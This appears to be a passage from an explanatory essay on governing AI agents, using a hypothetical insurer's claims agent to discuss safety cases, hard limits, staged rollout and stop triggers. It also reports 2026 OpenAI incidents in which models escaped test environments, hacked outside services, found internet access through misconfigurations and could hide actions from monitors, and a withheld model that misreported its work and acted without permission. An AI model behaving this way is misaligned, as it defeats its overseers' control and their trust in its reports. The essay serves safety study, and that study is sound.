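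The rule can also be too lenient, because a company can document a process that doesn't work well. The insurer could have a written appeals procedure and still reject nearly every appeal. Konrad and colleagues would require the insurer to report how long appeals take and how they end, which should help, but its score would still be 1.

Their answer for areas where nobody can check the output is less convincing. They would forbid the AI system from acting alone there but let it advise a named person who is accountable for the decision. If that person can't tell good advice from bad, they take the blame for a machine they can't supervise, which is the problem Bainbridge described. It would be safer to restrict the system to advice that the person can check.

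### Evidence from inside the model

Outside checks are weakest against a hidden objective, which behavioural tests may never reveal. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, to test models' behaviour and examine evidence from inside them before release.

In the proposed trial, the developer makes a narrow claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and supports it with the three kinds of internal evidence described earlier, including a probe. Before the evaluation begins, an independent party sets the minimum results, and the developer and evaluator agree on how much computing power the evaluator may use. The evaluator then tries to reproduce all three kinds of evidence in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret, and publishes a report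 whether or not the evidence holds up.

One of the minimum results is an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, but a probe that only just reached it could still miss many harmful cases. If the scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of the same width, and the evaluator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the probe would catch only about half of the harmful ones. For a claim about mass-casualty weapons, the evaluator should also set a minimum for the proportion of harmful cases caught.

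Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think evaluators can already run probes and smaller patching experiments securely on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they call full patching experiments on models with 405 billion or more aspirational. The trial may therefore be hardest to run on the most capable models, where a hidden objective could do the most damage.

The two proposals conflict less than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for many ordinary claims, and say that interpretability isn't mature enough to settle the most serious ones on its own. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is plausibly the most direct sign of a deceptive objective, and call it necessary wherever no other evidence is reliable. Both groups want outsiders to apply criteria fixed in advance and to publish unfavourable findings.

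They differ mainly in what they want people to approve. Konrad and colleagues want people to approve a use of the model, while Seth and Sankarapu focus on claims about the model itself. If the evidence for such a claim can't meet the standard, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers to prove a narrower claim. The official claim would then better match the evidence, but the model wouldn't be any safer. The insurer would still have to arrange its agent's work so that any hidden objective could do little harm.

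### A small safety case

A safety case is a way to set out such an arrangement so that others can criticise it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers of the most advanced AI to explain why they think their systems pose no unacceptable risk. That paper doesn't cover companies that build products on other developers' models, but the insurer could use the same format:

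- *Claim:* A fault in the agent can't cause it to pay out more than £1 million in a day.
- *Argument:* The agent can send money only through software that counts its payments and stops them at £1 million, and the agent can't change that software.
- *Evidence:* The insurer has a list of every program the agent can reach. Staff have tried and failed to send money by other routes, and they repeat these attempts whenever anyone connects a new tool. In a trial run, the software stopped payments at the limit.

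A good reviewer would look for cases where the argument fails. She might ask what happens to payments already on their way when the software stops. If these could total £40,000, the claim is false as written, and the insurer should lower the limit to £960,000.

This safety case doesn't depend on how the model works, so it should still hold after the model is updated, though perhaps not after a new tool is connected. The statement that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims is much harder to support. The insurer would have to argue that its test claims resembled real ones, that the model hasn't changed since the test, and that the agent doesn't treat test claims differently from real ones. By writing out both cases, the insurer can see which of its promises depend on facts about the model that it can't check.

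A safety case can also mislead people, since the organisation that writes it usually wants approval. A reviewer may find every step convincing and not notice that the document never mentions wrongful refusals.

### Safety cases for training

Developers also need to decide whether it is safe to continue training a model, because a model that can use tools may do harm before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and rewarding those that succeed. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It expects that making AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour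 emerges at each level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train models to behave well, contain them and monitor them. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case for a training run, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

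Individual vetoes should catch more flaws than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If any one of them can stop the run, they will stop it 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if two have to agree. But this assumes they miss flaws independently, which is doubtful when they work for the same company and read the same document. Vetoes also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, they will block 27% of them.

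The dissenting report may be more valuable, because it gives someone the job of finding what the first document left out. A dissenter from outside the company would be better still. The guidelines do give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### Using limits in place of knowledge

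The safety case for the payment limit works because the insurer doesn't need to know why its agent might overpay if the agent can't pay out enough to matter. The insurer can deal with other gaps in its understanding in a similar way.

An insurer could start by letting its AI agent handle fewer types of claim. The agent might settle claims for burst pipes, broken windows and minor car damage, and pass everything else to a person, including subsidence, disputes over who was driving, and any claim from a family that has had to leave its home. The insurer could add a type of claim once it had tested the agent on it. Staff would have to handle the excluded claims, so the insurer would have a reason to run those tests.

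The agent should also have no access to bank details or to the refunds department's software, even if its instructions already prohibit using them. Without access, it can't use them even if the model fails to follow those instructions.

Making the agent's decisions reversible would help claimants most. The agent now refuses claims on its own, and the staff's random reviews find only about four of its 200 wrongful refusals a year. Suppose it refuses 6% of all claims, or 12,000 a year. The insurer could treat each refusal as a recommendation and have an employee decide the claim before the claimant hears anything. At 20 minutes each, this would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. If these employees corrected nine in ten of the wrongful refusals, only 20 a year would reach claimants.

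The insurer could do this without knowing anything more about why the agent refuses claims. But staff should see the agent's recommendation only after making their own decision, or they may defer to it. The rule also needs to cover very low payments, since paying £50 for a £3,000 roof is effectively a refusal. The insurer might have staff decide every claim where the agent proposes paying less than 70% of the repair estimate.

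A staged release limits the harm from unforeseen faults. The agent could start with 1% of claims, with staff checking everything it does and the insurer's existing claims handlers settling the rest. It would handle about 300 claims in 55 days. If staff found no mistakes, the insurer could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1 in 100. The agent could then handle 10% of claims for another 55 days. Checking those claims, about 3,000 in all, would take 18 hours of staff time a day. If staff again found no mistakes, that would be fairly good evidence of an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

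If staff found one mistake in the second stage, the insurer could extend it to about 4,750 claims and go ahead if they found no more. The extension would raise the chance of passing an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 from about 5% to almost 8%. The insurer should therefore decide whether to allow an extension before the stage begins.

Staging works poorly with frequent updates. The two stages take 110 days, so if the AI company replaced the model every six months, each version would do the whole job for only about ten weeks. The insurer could shorten the stages for an update that hardly changes the results of its nightly tests, but this would be risky because those tests are poor at detecting rare errors. The insurer would do better to negotiate longer access to each version.

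### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent money on a system, or promised it to customers, have reasons to explain away bad news. OpenAI released its sycophantic update even though some testers felt uneasy about it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, organisations set the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. The insurer should likewise decide at the planning stage what would be reason to stop the agent.

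| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals that staff correct | 30 in a month, where about 15 is usual | The agent goes back to 10% of claims the next day |
| Nightly test on 500 old claims | 40 changed decisions, where four is usual | The insurer restores the previous version before morning |
| Claims for the rare type of roof damage | More than 57 in a week | People take over these claims the same day |
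| A payment that bypasses the counting software | One | All payments stop automatically |
| A new version of the model | Any | The new version starts at 1% of claims |

The first trigger works much better than one based on random reviews. If the rate of wrongful refusals rose to 1 in 100, staff checking every refusal would correct about five a day, enough to set off the trigger within a week. Random reviews alone could easily miss the rise for a month. A limit can therefore also improve monitoring.

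Each trigger needs a named employee who can act on it without asking the manager responsible for the savings from the agent. The insurer should also write down the conditions for restarting the agent. Otherwise the person who stopped it will face pressure to switch it back on as soon as the backlog grows.

Without the agent, six employees who each work eight hours a day and spend 20 minutes on a claim could settle 144 of the roughly 550 claims that arrive each day. After a week, more than 2,800 claims would be waiting, and an insurer that couldn't manage that backlog would have no practical way to pause the agent.

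It could reduce the pressure by keeping a much simpler program ready to take over. The program might check whether the policy is in force, whether the claimant has proved their identity, and whether there is a receipt for emergency repairs. If all three answers are yes, it pays up to £300 towards the repairs. It then queues every claim for a person to handle. There are eight combinations of answers, so staff could test them all, which nobody could do with the agent. Even if every claimant qualified, the program would pay out at most £165,000 a day.

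This simple program would do the job badly, but it would keep families going for a few weeks while people found out what was wrong. The switch between the two programs mustn't depend on the agent's own reports, because a confused agent might never report a problem, and then the simple program wouldn't take over.

All these limits rely on knowledge of something other than the model, such as the insurer's network or its staff's workload. That is usually better because the network is easier to inspect than the model. But an untested limit may not actually be in force, and a capable agent may find holes in it that the designers missed.

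### What OpenAI did in 2026

The clearest recent test of these ideas came in 2026, when OpenAI paused work several times and withheld a model. Most of the details come from OpenAI itself.

The first case concerned a model that could work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, employees saw failures that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A staged release is meant to work roughly this way, with a small group of users finding problems so that the company can respond before more people have the model.

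The second case was much more serious. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped letting frontier models execute code in its research clusters. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. It also said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

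They didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and services that staff had misconfigured. OpenAI then fixed these problems.

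The agents' success shows why people have to attack the limits they set instead of trusting the design. It also makes the evidence for restarting hard to judge. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said its tests had turned up no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That careful wording leaves open routes that are difficult to exploit or that the agents didn't find. OpenAI is also claiming that something is absent, but engineers can inspect a network much more fully than a model's objectives.

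Independent checks were further behind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. By the standard Konrad and colleagues propose, this would not count as an independent check.

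OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was more straightforward. The company announced on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model as planned. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains why. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

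Tests of behaviour support a decision like this well, because OpenAI had seen the faults and didn't need to prove that any were absent, or to explain them, before it withheld the model. An explanation may matter more for future models, which OpenAI hopes to train from the same base model. A different training run might avoid the faults if they came from the later training, but if they came partly from the base model, more training might only hide them from the tests, as happened with some of the repaired models described earlier.

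OpenAI has since begun to use limits more routinely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its public release. OpenAI says it relies heavily on containment during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Unlike the insurer, OpenAI has the weights, but it uses limits for the same reason.

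The company also acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, reports that OpenAI now wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, so the check can't be applied yet.
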